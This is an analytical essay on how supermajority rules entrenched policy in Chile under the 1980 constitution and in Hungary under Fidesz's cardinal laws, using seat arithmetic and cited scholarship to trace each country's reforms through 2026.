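When Congress met in March 1990, the Senate had 47 members, of whom 38 were elected and nine appointed. The Concertación had 22 of the elected seats and the right had the other 16. An organic law needed the votes of four sevenths of the Senate, or 27 senators, so the coalition was five short. Without the appointed senators, the threshold would have been 22 votes, which the coalition had.

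The Concertación had won 69 of the 120 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, which had no appointed members. This was exactly the number needed for the four-sevenths majority required to change the organic laws. Without the nine appointed senators, a united Concertación could therefore have rewritten those laws, subject to review by the Tribunal.

| Decision | Votes needed with 47 senators | Coalition's position with 22 | Votes needed with 38 senators | Coalition's position with 22 |
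|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members | 24 | 2 short | 20 | 2 to spare |
| Organic law (4/7) | 27 | 5 short | 22 | Exactly enough |
| Amendment (3/5) | 29 | 7 short | 23 | 1 short |
| Amendment of key chapters (2/3) | 32 | 10 short | 26 | 4 short |

The appointed senators were decisive for organic laws and for bills that needed a majority of all members. They mattered less for constitutional amendments, because the amendment thresholds would have stopped the coalition from passing those alone even in a fully elected Senate. But in that case the right would have had far fewer votes to spare.

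If all nine appointed senators opposed an organic law, it needed the votes of 27 of the 38 elected senators, or 71 per cent. The 1989 compromise had lowered this share from 81 per cent. The original Senate had 26 elected and nine appointed members, so a three-fifths majority required 21 votes. The twelve seats added by the compromise would alone have reduced the share to 76 per cent, and the change from three fifths to four sevenths accounts for the rest.

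The coalition could hardly expect to win the missing seats at the next election. There were nineteen districts with two seats each, so a coalition that won one seat in every district had 19 senators and needed to win both seats in eight districts to reach 27. In a two-way race, winning both seats required more than two thirds of the district's vote. Only about half of the elected Senate seats came up every four years, so one good election would not have been enough unless most of those eight victories fell in the same year.

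The table assumes that the appointed senators voted as a bloc, which is the worst case for the government. It also assumes that the Concertación was eager to use every vote it had, which Montes and Vial doubt. They argue that the coalition's leaders wanted to keep inflation low, investors calm and the army in its barracks, and did not entirely mind being able to blame an undemocratic Senate for delayed reforms. The vote counts show that the right had a veto, but some of the laws it protected might have survived for a while without one.

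### The argument over the quorums

The main defences of Chile's supermajority thresholds date from 2009 to 2012, after Congress had abolished the appointed senators, so they apply to a milder system than the one Aylwin faced.

*Constituent Assembly* (September 2012), a paper by the free-market think tank Libertad y Desarrollo, argues against calls for a new constitution. It places Chile in the middle of an international comparison of amendment rules, alongside Spain, Portugal and Finland, and counts more than 240 changes to the constitution's articles by 2010. It also says that centre-left governments ran the country under this constitution for twenty years, and raised taxes and reformed labour law and pensions by simple majority. It concedes that organic laws are not common worldwide, but names Hungary, Austria and Albania among the countries with even higher thresholds for certain laws.

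Hungary is an awkward example because the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, had just recommended that it restrict its two-thirds laws to specific questions, as Libertad y Desarrollo's own notes mention. The number of amendments shows only that Chile could change its constitution when the right agreed, which nobody disputed. Under Aylwin and his successor, at least four attempts to remove the authoritarian enclaves failed for lack of right-wing votes.

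The lawyer Sergio Verdugo Ramírez offers a more careful defence in a later article, *Las justificaciones de la regla de quórum supra-mayoritaria de las leyes orgánicas* (Verdugo, 2012). He separates general reasons for a threshold, such as stability and the protection of minorities, from reasons specific to the subject of each law. A law on municipalities may need protection to stop the central government from taking away their autonomy, while a law on the comptroller general protects an office that has to check the government of the day. He complains that critics attack only the general reasons and ignore the specific ones.

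Verdugo also argues that organic laws should not be rejected because they originated under a dictatorship. Elected legislators have used the same technique repeatedly since 1990, including for the public prosecutor's office in 1997 and primary elections in 2010. Earlier defenders had pointed to France and Spain, but he agrees with critics that these are bad examples, because neither country sets an especially high threshold for its organic laws.

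Critics, including the legal scholars Fernando Atria and Jaime Bassa, mainly argue that the regime distrusted majorities and designed these laws to preserve its own institutions, and that a minority veto is undemocratic whatever its origin. Verdugo replies to the second argument that others describe as stability what the critics call inflexibility.

This is true, but it leaves open which laws are being kept stable. When the drafters discussed organic laws in 1978, one argument for the high threshold was that such important rules should come as close as possible to the general will. That is a respectable reason to require broad agreement for a new law, but not for repealing the education law of March 1990, which the regime had enacted without needing anyone else's agreement. Verdugo's case is much better for the organic laws that Congress passed by four sevenths after 1990. He is also right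 that each subject should be judged separately, but that would have supported a simple remedy for the inherited laws, which was to let the first elected Congress confirm or replace them by an ordinary majority and apply the threshold only afterwards.

By 2012 the two sides of the debate over organic laws were closer than they sounded. Fernando Muñoz, one of the few academics to call for the repeal of these laws, accepted supermajorities where they protected the fundamental rights of minorities. Libertad y Desarrollo was willing to shorten the list of subjects that required organic laws and to reconsider the four-sevenths threshold. But shortening the list meant amending the constitution, which still required the right's votes.

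## How was Chile's system undone, and why did it take decades?

Chile took more than thirty years to remove the main protections in the 1980 constitution. It did so by amending the text, which it has never managed to replace. *Chile's 'Procedurally Regulated' Constitution-Making Process* (Javier Couso, 2021) counts 43 amendments in the constitution's first forty years. None passed without the consent of the right-wing parties, the political heirs of the military regime. Although the centre-left governed for most of the period after 1990, the pace of reform depended on when the right had its own reasons to make concessions.

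### Fifteen years of failed amendments

The 1989 compromise, which needed the junta's consent, did little to lower the thresholds for amending the constitution. George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players and Constitutional Change* (2018), describes it as cutting the threshold from two thirds to three fifths, but three fifths was already the general rule. Claudio Fuentes points out in *A Matter of the Few* that the threshold for the chapter on constitutional rights even rose to two thirds.

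Aylwin hardly tried to go further as president. As an opposition politician in 1984, he had argued that the only way out of the deadlock without humiliating anyone was to avoid the question of the constitution's legitimacy. In office, he told the country that reform bills would cause a confrontation in Congress and probably fail, because National Renovation had signalled that it thought the timing was wrong. He sought the right's votes for a tax reform instead. When his education minister, Ricardo Lagos, suggested restoring the president's power to dismiss senior officers, Aylwin replied that it was the wrong time for such a strong measure.

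His successor, Eduardo Frei, was bolder. After a military uprising in 1995, he sent Congress a package that would have abolished the appointed senators, changed the Constitutional Tribunal, weakened the National Security Council and let the president remove officers. The seat shares that Fuentes reports imply that Frei's coalition had 70 of the 120 deputies and 21 of the 38 elected senators, a majority of the elected members in both chambers. But abolishing the appointed senators required three fifths of each chamber, or 72 deputies and 29 of the 47 senators, so he was two deputies and eight senators short. In a fully elected Senate, he would have been only two senators short. The changes to the Tribunal and the Council required two thirds, and for those he was ten deputies and eleven senators short. He withdrew the package some months later.

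It is hard to count the amendments that had a majority of elected members behind them but missed the threshold, because a government that expects to lose usually withdraws its bill or never sends it. The four or more failed attempts under Aylwin and Frei are therefore a minimum. For bills sent by presidents, Fuentes's figures give a rough upper limit of 23, since presidents sent Congress 40 constitutional amendment bills between March 1990 and March 2010 and Congress approved 17. Some of the 23 may have failed for other reasons, such as quarrels within the coalition. Legislators introduced another 302 bills, of which only seven passed, but many of the others probably never had majority support.

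### Why the right gave up the appointed senators

Lagos became president in March 2000 and called for a full review of the constitution. By July both the governing coalition and the right had introduced bills in the Senate that would abolish the appointed senators. Agreement on everything else took 61 months. The Senate alone spent more than four years on the bills. The two chambers then disagreed, and the constitution had no procedure for reconciling them. Lagos got around this by issuing 27 vetoes, and an informal commission of legislators and officials negotiated their wording. Fuentes identifies fewer than thirty people who had much influence on the result.

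Congress ratified the reform by 150 votes to 3, and it was published on 26 August 2005, according to the annotated constitution issued by the Ministerio del Interior. The reform ended appointed and lifetime seats in the Senate, let the president remove the military commanders, and greatly reduced the National Security Council's powers.

The right changed its mind even though the balance between the two blocs had barely moved since 1990. Fuentes attributes the change to the right's expectations about the future. Its candidate, Joaquín Lavín, had lost the presidential runoff of January 2000 by only 2.6 percentage points, so the right had good reason to move closer to public opinion. Pinochet was also becoming an embarrassment. British police had arrested him in London in 1998, and American investigators later found that he held more than $13 million at a Washington bank.

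The appointed Senate seats, which had protected the right for a decade, were also about to favour the centre-left. Lagos would soon be able to fill some of them with his own supporters, and both he and Frei qualified for seats for life because each had a six-year term. These additions would not have been enough to amend the constitution, but they would have given the centre-left a majority in the Senate. *Shifting the Status Quo* (Fuentes, 2015) attributes the reform to such short-term calculations by the right-wing parties.

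In return, the right won three of the five demands that Tsebelis lists from its original proposal: more power for the lower house to question ministers, easier creation of investigative committees, and a stronger Constitutional Tribunal. The elected majority had therefore removed one veto on its power but strengthened another, the Tribunal's, which proved valuable to the right. In 2018, Couso writes, the Tribunal struck down most of a consumer protection bill and a ban on profit-seeking by the controllers of private universities.

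Tsebelis takes a more positive view of the bargain. He argues that because the two coalitions were about equally strong, neither could tell which side new rules would favour, so both could concentrate on improving the institutions. Rules adopted under this kind of uncertainty are called veil-of-ignorance rules. His argument fits the new powers to question ministers quite well, since either side might have won the next presidential election, but it fits the appointed senators badly, because everyone knew when the next appointments were due and who would make them. Lagos complained to Fuentes that sitting politicians had written the reforms "with a calculator".

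No party in Congress proposed changing the thresholds for amendments or organic laws. The left of the governing coalition had almost no reason to raise the subject, because it had no prospect of getting the necessary votes and there was little public pressure.

### The electoral law and Bachelet's constitution

In 2005 the right also refused to discuss a proportional electoral system. A compromise moved the two-seat system from the constitution to an organic law, which lowered the threshold for changing it from three fifths to four sevenths. But the number of deputies stayed in the constitution, so a reform that altered the size of the chamber still needed three fifths. Lagos admitted that the system remained as hard to change as before.

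Congress finally replaced the binomial electoral system with a proportional one in 2015, during Michelle Bachelet's second presidency. According to Couso, her coalition controlled about 55 per cent of Congress, which would be around 66 of the 120 deputies. It therefore needed only three more votes in that chamber to pass an organic law and about six to pass an ordinary amendment. The draft paper *Why Elites Sometimes Undo Their Own Constitutional Privileges* (Albertus, Menaldo and Rojas-Vallejos, 2024) credits both main blocs with the reform, although the reform weakened their joint hold on Congress and let in many new parties. Congress also grew to 155 deputies and 50 senators, which reduced the risk to sitting members.

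Bachelet's other constitutional project had to meet the higher threshold. By 2013 a student movement had linked its demands to the constitution, and she campaigned on a promise to replace it by a process that was "democratic, participatory, and institutional". By "institutional" she meant that she would use the existing amendment procedure. She therefore had to change the chapter on amendment, which required two thirds of both chambers, or 80 deputies and 26 senators. The appointed senators were gone by then, but she was still about fourteen deputies short.

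Bachelet tried to make a new constitution politically unavoidable. Her government invited citizens to discuss it in small groups or send proposals online, and appointed observers from various parties and civil society to keep the process fair. The right-wing parties encouraged a few sympathetic constitutional scholars to join as observers, perhaps because they feared that millions of people would take part. When only around 200,000 did, most of them Bachelet's supporters, the parties quietly withdrew. They argued that the existing constitution had been amended so much that it was already a different one, and that a country without a crisis did not need to replace it. Bachelet sent Congress a draft a few days before she left office in March 2018, which Couso calls a merely symbolic gesture.

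Some scholars, including Sergio Verdugo, blame Bachelet for appealing to the public instead of working with the parties. Couso replies that no amount of negotiation would have persuaded the right, because some of its politicians liked the constitution and others thought stable democracies should not rewrite their constitutions. The record supports Couso's view, although Bachelet's method gave the right little reason to reconsider.

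Tsebelis had explained in general terms why she would probably fail. In a simple example, seven legislators stand in a line from left to right, and each prefers rules close to his or her own position. If a change needs five votes, any rule between the third and fifth legislators is safe, because fewer than five will agree to move it in either direction. If a change needs six votes, the safe range widens to run from the second legislator to the sixth. Tsebelis calls this range the core. When opinion shifts, a rule may fall outside the smaller core but remain inside the larger one, so a country can be able to pass many separate amendments under a three-fifths rule and still be unable to replace its constitution under a two-thirds rule.

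He also found an apparent way out through a plebiscite, but a president cannot use it without Congress's cooperation. The president can call a plebiscite only after rejecting an amendment that both chambers then insist on by two thirds, so Congress can keep the existing rule by declining to insist.

Tsebelis concluded that only symbolic changes were likely. This was a good forecast for Bachelet's project, but the legislators' positions were less fixed than he assumed.

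### The agreement of November 2019

In October 2019 Chile had its largest and most violent protests since the return of democracy. Protesters first made demands about pensions, health care and other social policies, and soon called for a new constitution. President Sebastián Piñera, a conservative who had ruled out any constitutional change the year before, now asked for a national agreement. Most of the parties signed one on 15 November. The Communist Party did not, and the Independent Democratic Union, the more conservative of the two main right-wing parties, joined only at the last minute.

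*Deepening Democracy* (Negretto 2021) describes the agreement's three stages. Voters would first decide whether they wanted a new constitution and what kind of body should write it. An elected convention would then have nine months, or twelve at most, to produce a draft, and a second referendum with compulsory voting would accept or reject it. In December, Congress added thirteen articles to the 1980 constitution to regulate how that constitution would be replaced. Changing the amendment chapter still required two thirds of both chambers, so the reform needed the right's consent, as it had under Bachelet.

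Each side made a large concession. The right got a rule that two thirds of the convention had to approve every provision, which it wanted because it expected to win at least a third of the seats. The left got the "blank page", which meant that the 1980 text would not apply by default where the convention failed to agree. The right could veto new provisions but could no longer use its veto to keep the old ones.

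The right agreed in a few weeks to something it had refused for years, and Albertus and his co-authors offer a formal model of such reversals. In their model, a small radical group proposes a bill to remove a privilege, which needs the support of a fixed number of legislators to pass. Other legislators announce their support one at a time and cannot withdraw it. The longer nobody joins, the more likely the bill is to die, so hesitant members cannot wait indefinitely. Most of them normally stay out, but an unexpected shock can convince them that the proposal is far more popular than they had believed. Moderates then join because they want to be re-elected, some conservatives follow, and a conservative president lets the bill pass, often after threatening a veto to soften it.

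Albertus and colleagues apply the model to Chile's private pension system, another legacy of the dictatorship. In 2020 and 2021 Congress voted three times, by supermajorities, to let people withdraw savings from their accounts, and the withdrawals totalled 19 per cent of GDP. Communists and their allies had wanted to abolish the private system. Piñera opposed the withdrawals but did not veto them, and the private system survived.

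Chile is a single case, chosen to illustrate the model, and a decisive shock is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. The model also assumes a legislature elected by proportional representation, which Chile did not have in 2005. The model explains the sudden surrender of 2019 well, but Fuentes's account of forward-looking bargaining better explains the slow deal that abolished the appointed Senate seats.

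### Two rejected drafts and lower thresholds

In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters chose to have a new constitution. In the May 2021 election for the convention, the right did much worse than it had expected, winning 37 of the 155 seats when it needed 52 to block a two-thirds majority. The right had demanded the two-thirds rule for its own protection, but the other members could now reach the required 104 votes without any conservatives.

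The convention finished its draft on time, but on 4 September 2022 about 62 per cent of voters rejected it. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo (2023), in *Chile's failed constitutional intent*, blame disagreement about what the constitution was supposed to fix, the short deadline, the many independents with no experience of legislative bargaining, and public disgust with politics. They studied the convention's committee on the political system, whose members often approved articles in committee and then voted them down on the floor to force a compromise. The full convention rejected 93 of the 95 articles in the committee's first report. Forcing compromise this way eventually produced agreements, but it looked chaotic on television.

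Opinion polls partly support their account, because voters who rejected the draft most often cited how the convention had worked. Some who gave that reason may also have objected to the content. The two articles that survived the first report established a "plurinational" state and the right of indigenous peoples to self-determination.

Congress had meanwhile lowered the thresholds. In *Boletín N° 15.062-07*, four senators (Rincón, Araya and colleagues, 2022) called the amendment rules extraordinarily rigid and described the original version as an authoritarian enclave. Their reform, *Ley Núm. 21.481* (Diario Oficial, 2022), set a single threshold of four sevenths for constitutional amendments. It appeared in the official gazette on 23 August, twelve days before the referendum. Passing it still required two thirds, and therefore votes from the right. The timing probably helped, because opponents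 of the draft constitution could now tell voters that the old one would be easier to amend even if they rejected the draft.

Organic laws now needed the same share of votes as the constitution itself, which made little sense. In 2023 Congress reduced their threshold to a majority of all members in office, as Libertad y Desarrollo's *Materias contempladas en la Propuesta Constitucional* (2023) explains. This second step was easier, because the first had already cut the price of an amendment to four sevenths. A leaflet from the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, translates four sevenths into 89 of the 155 deputies and 29 of the 50 senators. The other figures below follow from the same chamber sizes:

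| Decision | Old threshold | Deputies and senators needed | New threshold | Deputies and senators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending most chapters | 3/5 | 93 and 30 | 4/7 | 89 and 29 |
| Amending key chapters | 2/3 | 104 and 34 | 4/7 | 89 and 29 |
| Organic laws | 4/7 | 89 and 29 | Majority of all members | 78 and 26 |

For most amendments, the difference is only four deputies and one senator. It is much larger for the key chapters. Blocking a change to them once took 17 senators and now takes 22. Organic laws no longer need a supermajority.

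After the first draft failed, the parties designed a more controlled process. A commission of experts wrote a preliminary text, an elected council of 50 revised it, and a committee of experienced lawyers checked that it respected limits agreed in advance. The regional news site El Maule Informa reports that the lower house had to propose the lawyers as a single list by a four-sevenths vote, and the Senate had to ratify the list by the same margin. Voters elected the council on 7 May 2023 and this time gave the right a large majority, which rewrote the experts' text to suit its own preferences. On 17 December about 56 per cent of voters rejected that draft too.

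The 1980 constitution therefore remains in force in 2026, though without most of its original protections, and Congress still amends it. For example, *Ley Núm. 21.773* (Diario Oficial, 2025), published in October 2025, changed the voting rights of foreigners.

### Did the constitution block change or make the transition peaceful?

Defenders of gradual reform can point out that Chile's economy more than doubled in size after 1990 and that poverty fell from about 40 per cent to 10 per cent by 2018. The constitution also changed. Fuentes calculates that reforms between 1989 and 2010 affected 91 of its 120 articles, or 76 per cent, though this figure gives a minor correction the same weight as the abolition of the appointed senators.

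Couso thinks the transition succeeded despite the constitution. He credits Chile's long democratic history before 1973 and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made the left more moderate. This is plausible, but it leaves out that Pinochet's supporters had less to fear from losing power under rules they had written. Aylwin accepted those rules because he wanted to avoid a clash with the army. The protections may well have helped keep the peace until the late 1990s, while Pinochet still commanded the army.

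That argument is much weaker after 2005. By then civilians controlled the armed forces and the appointed senators had gone, but the amendment thresholds lasted another seventeen years. They protected the right's policy preferences from an elected majority, with no serious danger of a coup to justify them.

It is harder to establish how much policy the supermajority thresholds blocked. The centre-left gradually came to accept much of the economic model it had once opposed, including private pensions and a health system divided by income. Couso attributes this partly to the years in which it could not change these policies without the right's consent. In his account, the centre-left first resigned itself to the policies and then came to believe in them. If he is right, a count of defeated bills underestimates the effect of the thresholds, because politicians stopped proposing what they could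 not pass. But growth and falling poverty may have persuaded some of them, and researchers cannot separate the two explanations using the voting record.

The protests of 2019 are the best evidence that the delay did harm. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo argue that the two-seat system and the supermajority rules helped to stall reforms of education, health and pensions that the public had wanted for over a decade. They also argue that these rules made consensus harder to build, contrary to the usual claim that thresholds encourage parties to compromise. The 2005 agreement shows that the parties could still bargain when both sides had something to gain. But reaching it took five years and a retreat from the most divisive subjects, while the agreement to replace the constitution came after four weeks of unrest.

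## What did Hungary's cardinal laws put beyond the reach of an ordinary majority?

Unlike Chile's protective rules, which came from a departing junta, Hungary's came from an elected party. Fidesz, a nationalist party led by Viktor Orbán, won the 2010 election and governed with a small Christian Democratic ally until 2026. The constitution it passed in 2011, the Fundamental Law, reserves many subjects for cardinal laws, which need the votes of two thirds of the members of parliament present. A rival with an ordinary majority could have formed a government, but would probably have needed Fidesz's votes to change the basic rules on pensions, taxes, family support or state property.

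### From two-thirds laws to cardinal laws

Fidesz inherited the requirement that certain laws pass by a two-thirds majority. Hungary left communism in 1989 by thoroughly amending its 1949 constitution, and the amended text described itself as temporary. Szentgáli-Tóth explains in *Organic Laws/Cardinal Laws* that the drafters of the transition first introduced "laws with constitutional force", which ranked equally with the constitution, and that "laws adopted by two-thirds majority" replaced them in 1990. The constitution listed the subjects that needed such a law, most of them fundamental rights.

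The two-thirds requirement was meant to make rival parties agree on the ground rules. It originally covered subjects such as the justice system, elections, political parties, the Constitutional Court and citizenship, according to the legal scholar Beáta Bakó in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). It was a reasonable way to force compromise as long as no party expected to hold two thirds of the seats, and only one coalition had held that many before 2010.

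Fidesz and its ally won 68 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the vote. *The honouring of membership obligations to the Council of Europe by Hungary* (Kross and Papandreou, 2025) reports that parliament discussed the new constitution for nine days and rejected every opposition amendment. The opposition boycotted the final vote in April 2011. The new text renamed the laws that require a two-thirds majority "cardinal" laws. It removed most fundamental rights from the list of subjects these laws cover, kept or added many rules about state institutions, and added several areas of ordinary policy.

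Szentgáli-Tóth counts around 35 fields in all, most of them institutional. These include elections, courts, the central bank and the legal position of the president. Few people would object to special protection for an electoral law, at least if several parties had agreed on it. The policy subjects are harder to justify. By 2025 they included the following:

| Subject | What a cardinal law had to settle |
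|---|---|
| Families | Their protection |
| Pensions and taxes | The basic rules of the pension system and of sharing public burdens |
| State property | How to manage it, and limits on selling the most important assets |
| State monopolies | Which economic activities belong to the state alone |
| Asset management foundations | How to create, run and close them |
| Farmland and forests | Who may acquire and use them, and rules for family farms |

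Since 2021, according to Kross and Papandreou, the government has transferred universities, museums, farms and company shares to the foundations in the fifth row, whose boards consist largely of political appointees. They now own over 70 per cent of Hungarian higher education. By law, the foundations are meant to be independent of whichever government is in power, and elected officials have no formal oversight of them. A new government with an ordinary majority could neither direct the boards nor change the cardinal law that created them.

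In the year before the 2026 election, Fidesz also put new restrictions on rights into cardinal laws. Bakó's Verfassungsblog article describes two. One let the justice minister suspend the Hungarian citizenship of people who threatened public order and were also citizens of certain other countries. The other let municipalities decide who could settle in them and on what conditions.

Some entries on the list were vague. The article on pensions and taxes covers only "basic rules", so a new majority might have argued that a particular tax rate was not basic and needed only an ordinary law. But Szentgáli-Tóth notes that the Constitutional Court can annul a law passed without a required two-thirds majority. A quarter of the members of parliament can ask the Court to review any law, so Fidesz would have needed only 50 seats in opposition to bring such a dispute before judges it had mostly chosen.

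The drafters did leave governments free to organise themselves. An ordinary law can change the parts of a cardinal law that determine which ministries exist.

### Two thirds of whom?

Hungary's single-chamber parliament has 199 members. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Justice's *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), a constitutional amendment requires the votes of two thirds of all members, or 133. A cardinal law requires the votes of two thirds of the members present. Parliament can meet if more than half of its members attend, so in theory 67 votes could pass a cardinal law when 100 members are present.

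| Decision | Votes needed if all 199 attend | Votes needed if 150 attend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 100 | 76 |
| Cardinal law | 133 | 100 |
| Constitutional amendment | 133 | 133 |

The difference between two thirds of the members present and two thirds of all members matters most to a government just short of two thirds. Suppose the government has 132 seats and the opposition has 67. If everyone attends, a cardinal law needs 133 votes, so the government cannot pass one alone. If one opposition member is absent, it needs only 132 and passes, while a constitutional amendment would still fail. A government with 120 seats could pass a cardinal law if no more than 60 of the other 79 members attended. An opposition boycott could therefore allow the government to pass a cardinal law, although it would not help it pass an amendment.

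Voters could not easily bypass parliament either. The constitution bans referendums on amending it and on the content of laws on elections, the budget and national taxes.

Fidesz could meet these thresholds alone because the electoral system gave the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. It won two thirds of the seats again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, though it lost its supermajority in a 2015 by-election and did not regain it until the 2018 election. Kross and Papandreou count 19 Constitutional Court judges appointed since 2010. Fidesz had to bargain for opposition support on only four of them, all appointed during that gap.

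### Officials who outlast a government

Parliament serves for four years. The chief officials who check a government or apply its laws served much longer, according to *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* as it stood in January 2025:

| Office | Term | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court judges (15) | 12 years | Two thirds of all members of parliament |
| President of the State Audit Office | 12 years | Two thirds of all members |
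| Prosecutor general | 9 years | Two thirds of all members |
| President of the Curia, the supreme court | 9 years | Two thirds of all members |
| Head of the National Office for the Judiciary | 9 years | Two thirds of all members |
| Governor of the central bank | 6 years | President of the republic |
| President of the Budget Council | 6 years | President of the republic |
| President of the republic | 5 years | Parliament, by a simple plurality if nobody wins two thirds in the first round |

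A new government with an ordinary majority would have inherited nearly all of these officials. When their terms ended, it would have needed 133 votes to fill any of the first five offices. The presidency was the main exception. A united majority could elect its own candidate in the second round, but only once the office was vacant.

Fidesz filled several posts shortly before it lost power. Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term in office* (2026) reports that parliament elected Gábor Bálint Nagy as prosecutor general in June 2025. A full term would have lasted until 2034. Also in 2025, Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor, received a twelve-year term on the Constitutional Court and became its president.

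Long terms are a normal way to protect officials from pressure, and the same nine-year term could have protected a prosecutor general chosen jointly by government and opposition. The weakness was that one party chose the officials. In 2020, for example, parliament elected Zsolt András Varga to head the Curia, although the National Judicial Council, which is supposed to safeguard judicial independence, had opposed him by 13 votes to 1. A long term protects such an appointee from the next government, while the party that chose him has little reason to pressure him.

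Valenzuela's distinction between negotiated and imposed insulation only partly fits Hungary. Fidesz imposed its choices on the opposition, but it had won the elections that gave it the parliamentary votes to do so.

### From a refused budget to a dissolved parliament

Cardinal laws protected existing policies. The Budget Council (the "Fiscal Council" in the official English translation) could threaten the government itself. Its members were its own president, the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office. The president of the republic appointed the first two, and parliament chose the third by a two-thirds vote.

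*The Fundamental Law of Hungary* spreads the mechanism over several articles. Put together, they allowed the following sequence:

1. The government proposes a budget for the coming year. As long as public debt exceeds half of gross domestic product, the budget has to reduce the debt ratio, except during a special legal order or a long and serious recession.
2. The Council refuses its consent, and parliament cannot adopt the budget without it.
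3. The new year begins without a budget. The government may still collect taxes and spend money in proportion to the previous year's budget, so the state keeps running on the old spending plan.
4. Parliament has still not adopted a budget by 31 March. The president may now dissolve it, after asking for the views of the prime minister, the speaker and the leaders of the parliamentary groups. This right lasts until parliament adopts a budget.
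5. Voters elect a new parliament within 90 days, and its first budget needs the consent of the same Council.

A government that took office in May could therefore face another election by the end of the following June without losing a vote in parliament. Its majority could not change these rules, because the Council's veto and the president's right to dissolve parliament were in the constitution, which took 133 votes to amend.

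The Council's veto existed to enforce the debt rule, so the Council could not legally reject a budget merely because it disliked the government's priorities. But the article that grants the veto provides no way to override it. Judging next year's debt ratio also requires forecasts of growth and tax revenue, and officials who want to object can usually find a forecast that supports them.

The Constitutional Court was a smaller obstacle to a new government's budget. As long as debt exceeded half of gross domestic product, the Court could annul budget and tax laws only for procedural faults or for violating a few rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. Fidesz had introduced this limit, which would also have helped its opponents if they took office. It left the other check on public finance in the hands of three officials.

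No president ever dissolved parliament in this way. Between 2010 and April 2026, every parliament served its full four years and Fidesz governed throughout, so its appointees on the Council never faced another party's government. Even an unused threat can work, because a government that fears a veto may write the budget the Council wants.

Gizińska (2026) reports in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* that the next government took the danger seriously enough to abolish the veto within months.

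### The president and the law of December 2025

The last step in this sequence depended on the president. Tamás Sulyok, a former head of the Constitutional Court and an ally of Orbán, had taken office in 2024. He could also delay a new government's laws by returning them to parliament once or sending them to the Constitutional Court.

It was already hard to remove a president permanently. Parliament needed the votes of two thirds of all its members to begin an impeachment, and the Constitutional Court then decided the case. It needed two thirds of the members present to find that the president had been unable to do the job for more than 90 days. But an ordinary majority could find that the president was temporarily prevented from acting, and the speaker then exercised the president's powers until the obstacle ended. A new majority could have used this rule to suspend Sulyok and let its own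 speaker sign its laws.

On 10 December 2025, four months before the election, parliament closed this gap by 134 votes to 49. Hallam (2025), in *Hungary passes bill reinforcing president's post*, describes the measure as a constitutional change that replaced a simple majority with a two-thirds vote. But the final text of the bill, the Országgyűlés' *Az Alkotmánybírósággal összefüggő egyes törvények módosításáról* (2025), amends the law on the Constitutional Court, not the constitution. Parliament's legislative committee submitted it five days before the vote.

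Under the new rule, the Court had to review every finding of temporary incapacity within three working days, and the finding took effect only if the Court approved it. The judges also had to check that the finding would lapse as soon as the president declared in writing that he could work again, so a president who disagreed with his suspension could end it himself. The bill classed these provisions as cardinal, so an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

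Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, said Sulyok himself had pointed out a gap that invited abuse. Tisza, the main opposition party, called the bill further proof that the government was afraid of losing the election.

Gulyás was right that it is dangerous to let a majority suspend the head of state by declaring him unable to work, and judicial review is a sensible remedy. But Fidesz left this gap open while it was the only party with the votes to exploit it, and closed it when Tisza was about ten points ahead in the polls. It also gave the decision to a court whose president it had chosen that year. Sulyok had a fair claim to protection from an abusive suspension, but the timing suggests that Fidesz was mainly thinking of its own future in opposition.

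### The criticism and the defence

The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011), published six months before the constitution took effect, accepts the basic idea of cardinal laws. It lists Albania, Austria, Croatia, France and Montenegro as countries with similar laws, and says a special majority can be fully justified for the core of fundamental rights, judicial guarantees or parliament's rules of procedure.

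It objected to the number of subjects and the level of detail. It argued that family, social and tax policy belonged to ordinary politics, and that elections matter less as more policy moves beyond the reach of a simple majority. It warned that "the principle of democracy itself is at risk" if parliament also wrote very detailed rules into cardinal laws, and recommended keeping the two-thirds requirement only where there were strong reasons.

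The commission also made the opposite complaint about the courts, that the constitution said too little about the judiciary and left too much to cardinal laws. This is consistent with its other advice, because a cardinal law gives weak protection against a party that already has two thirds of the seats.

The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the commission's parent organisation, developed this point in a 2013 resolution, saying that a two-thirds majority did not free a party from the duty to seek consensus. Kross and Papandreou, its rapporteurs on Hungary, went further in September 2025 and called the country a textbook example of how a supermajority rule can fail. They argued that the rule is a useful check when no party can meet the threshold alone, but harms democracy when one party can. In their draft resolution, they accused Fidesz of using the constitution and cardinal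 laws to cement its political preferences.

Fidesz's defenders could point to the two-thirds laws Hungary had used since the transition, and to the foreign examples in the commission's own opinion. The constitution's stated reason for protecting the rules on pensions and public burdens is to meet common needs predictably and give old people a secure livelihood. Gizińska notes that the official purpose of the long terms was institutional stability.

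The government also disputed how critical the Venice Commission had been. In HCLU's *NGOs analyze Government reactions concerning the Venice Commission's opinion*, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and two other organisations replied that the opinion criticised the constitution thoroughly and that misleading statements from the governing parties could give the public a false impression of the opinion. The opinion supports the organisations on cardinal laws. The commission approved of the technique but said that such laws covered "far too many" subjects.

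Predictability is the most serious part of the defence, because people plan their retirement over decades. But the two-thirds rule made pensions no more predictable while Fidesz held two thirds of the seats. Fidesz could change the pension rules as easily as the constitution, which it amended 15 times by April 2025, often within weeks in the later cases. The rule would protect pensions only after Fidesz lost its supermajority, and it would then preserve whatever rules Fidesz had written last.

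Bakó argues in her Verfassungsblog article that Fidesz expected its successors to have only a simple majority, and did not foresee that the electoral system might favour another party. The cardinal laws, the long terms of office and the budget veto could together have constrained a new government for years if it held 132 seats or fewer, but Tisza won more than two thirds of the seats in April 2026.

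## What happened when Hungary's opposition won two thirds of the seats?

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, the centre-right party of Péter Magyar, won between 53 and 54 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, eight more than the 133 needed to amend the constitution. The new government could therefore change anything that Fidesz had entrenched. It took office on 12 May and had amended the constitution twice by mid-July.

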